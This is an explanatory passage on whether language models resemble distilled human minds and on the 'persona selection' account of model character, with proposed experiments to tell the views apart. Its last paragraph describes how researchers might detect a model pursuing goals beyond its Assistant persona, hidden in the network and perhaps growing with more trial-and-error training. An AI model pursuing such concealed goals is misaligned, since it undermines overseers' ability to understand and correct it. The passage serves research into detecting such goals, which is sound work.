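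Critics reply that the argument would also apply to a perfect predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same text with the same aim and work nothing like a human mind. The brain comparisons mostly concern brain regions that process language or meaning, not all of human thought. Writing also leaves out most of people's thinking. Two systems can give the same outputs by different steps, as the two circuits for "exactly one signature" do.

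The comparison with distillation is therefore better evidence about concepts and character than about procedures. A network trained on human writing can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, which a network trained only on another species' writing could not do. But it may have learned what people would say without learning to care about it. Similarity to humans would not make a model safe either, as some defenders of this view admit, because people do terrible things to one another.

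### Observations that would separate the views

Researchers could test whether people and language models use similar procedures by training both to predict a new kind of sequence and comparing their mistakes. If both made the same unusual mistakes, and continued to do so as they improved, this would be evidence of similar procedures. The evidence would be stronger if interventions inside the model revealed steps that people also report or that experiments on people support.

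One critic of the view that language models are human-like has bet that a model trained on extraterrestrial writing would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us. No such writing is available, but researchers could try a weaker test by training networks of the same design on human language and on other data, such as computer logs. If the networks worked in much the same way, the design would matter more than the human data. If the one trained on language resembled people much more closely, the case for seeing language models as distilled human minds would be stronger.

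Researchers could test the persona selection model by writing down, before they train a model, which characters a new set of training examples should favour and how the trained model should then behave in unrelated situations. The test would be most convincing if independent judges made the predictions and a rival theory predicted a different result.

The coin experiment suggests a way to look for goals beyond the Assistant's. Researchers could have a model write in the voices of many different characters, in stories, computer files and users' messages, and check whether it keeps favouring the same outcome. If the Assistant also prefers that outcome, its traits may have leaked into the other characters. If neither the Assistant nor any other character wants the outcome, and the model still favours it when researchers suppress the Assistant's features, something else in the network is probably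 pursuing it. Repeating the test as developers add more trial-and-error training would show whether such goals become more common.
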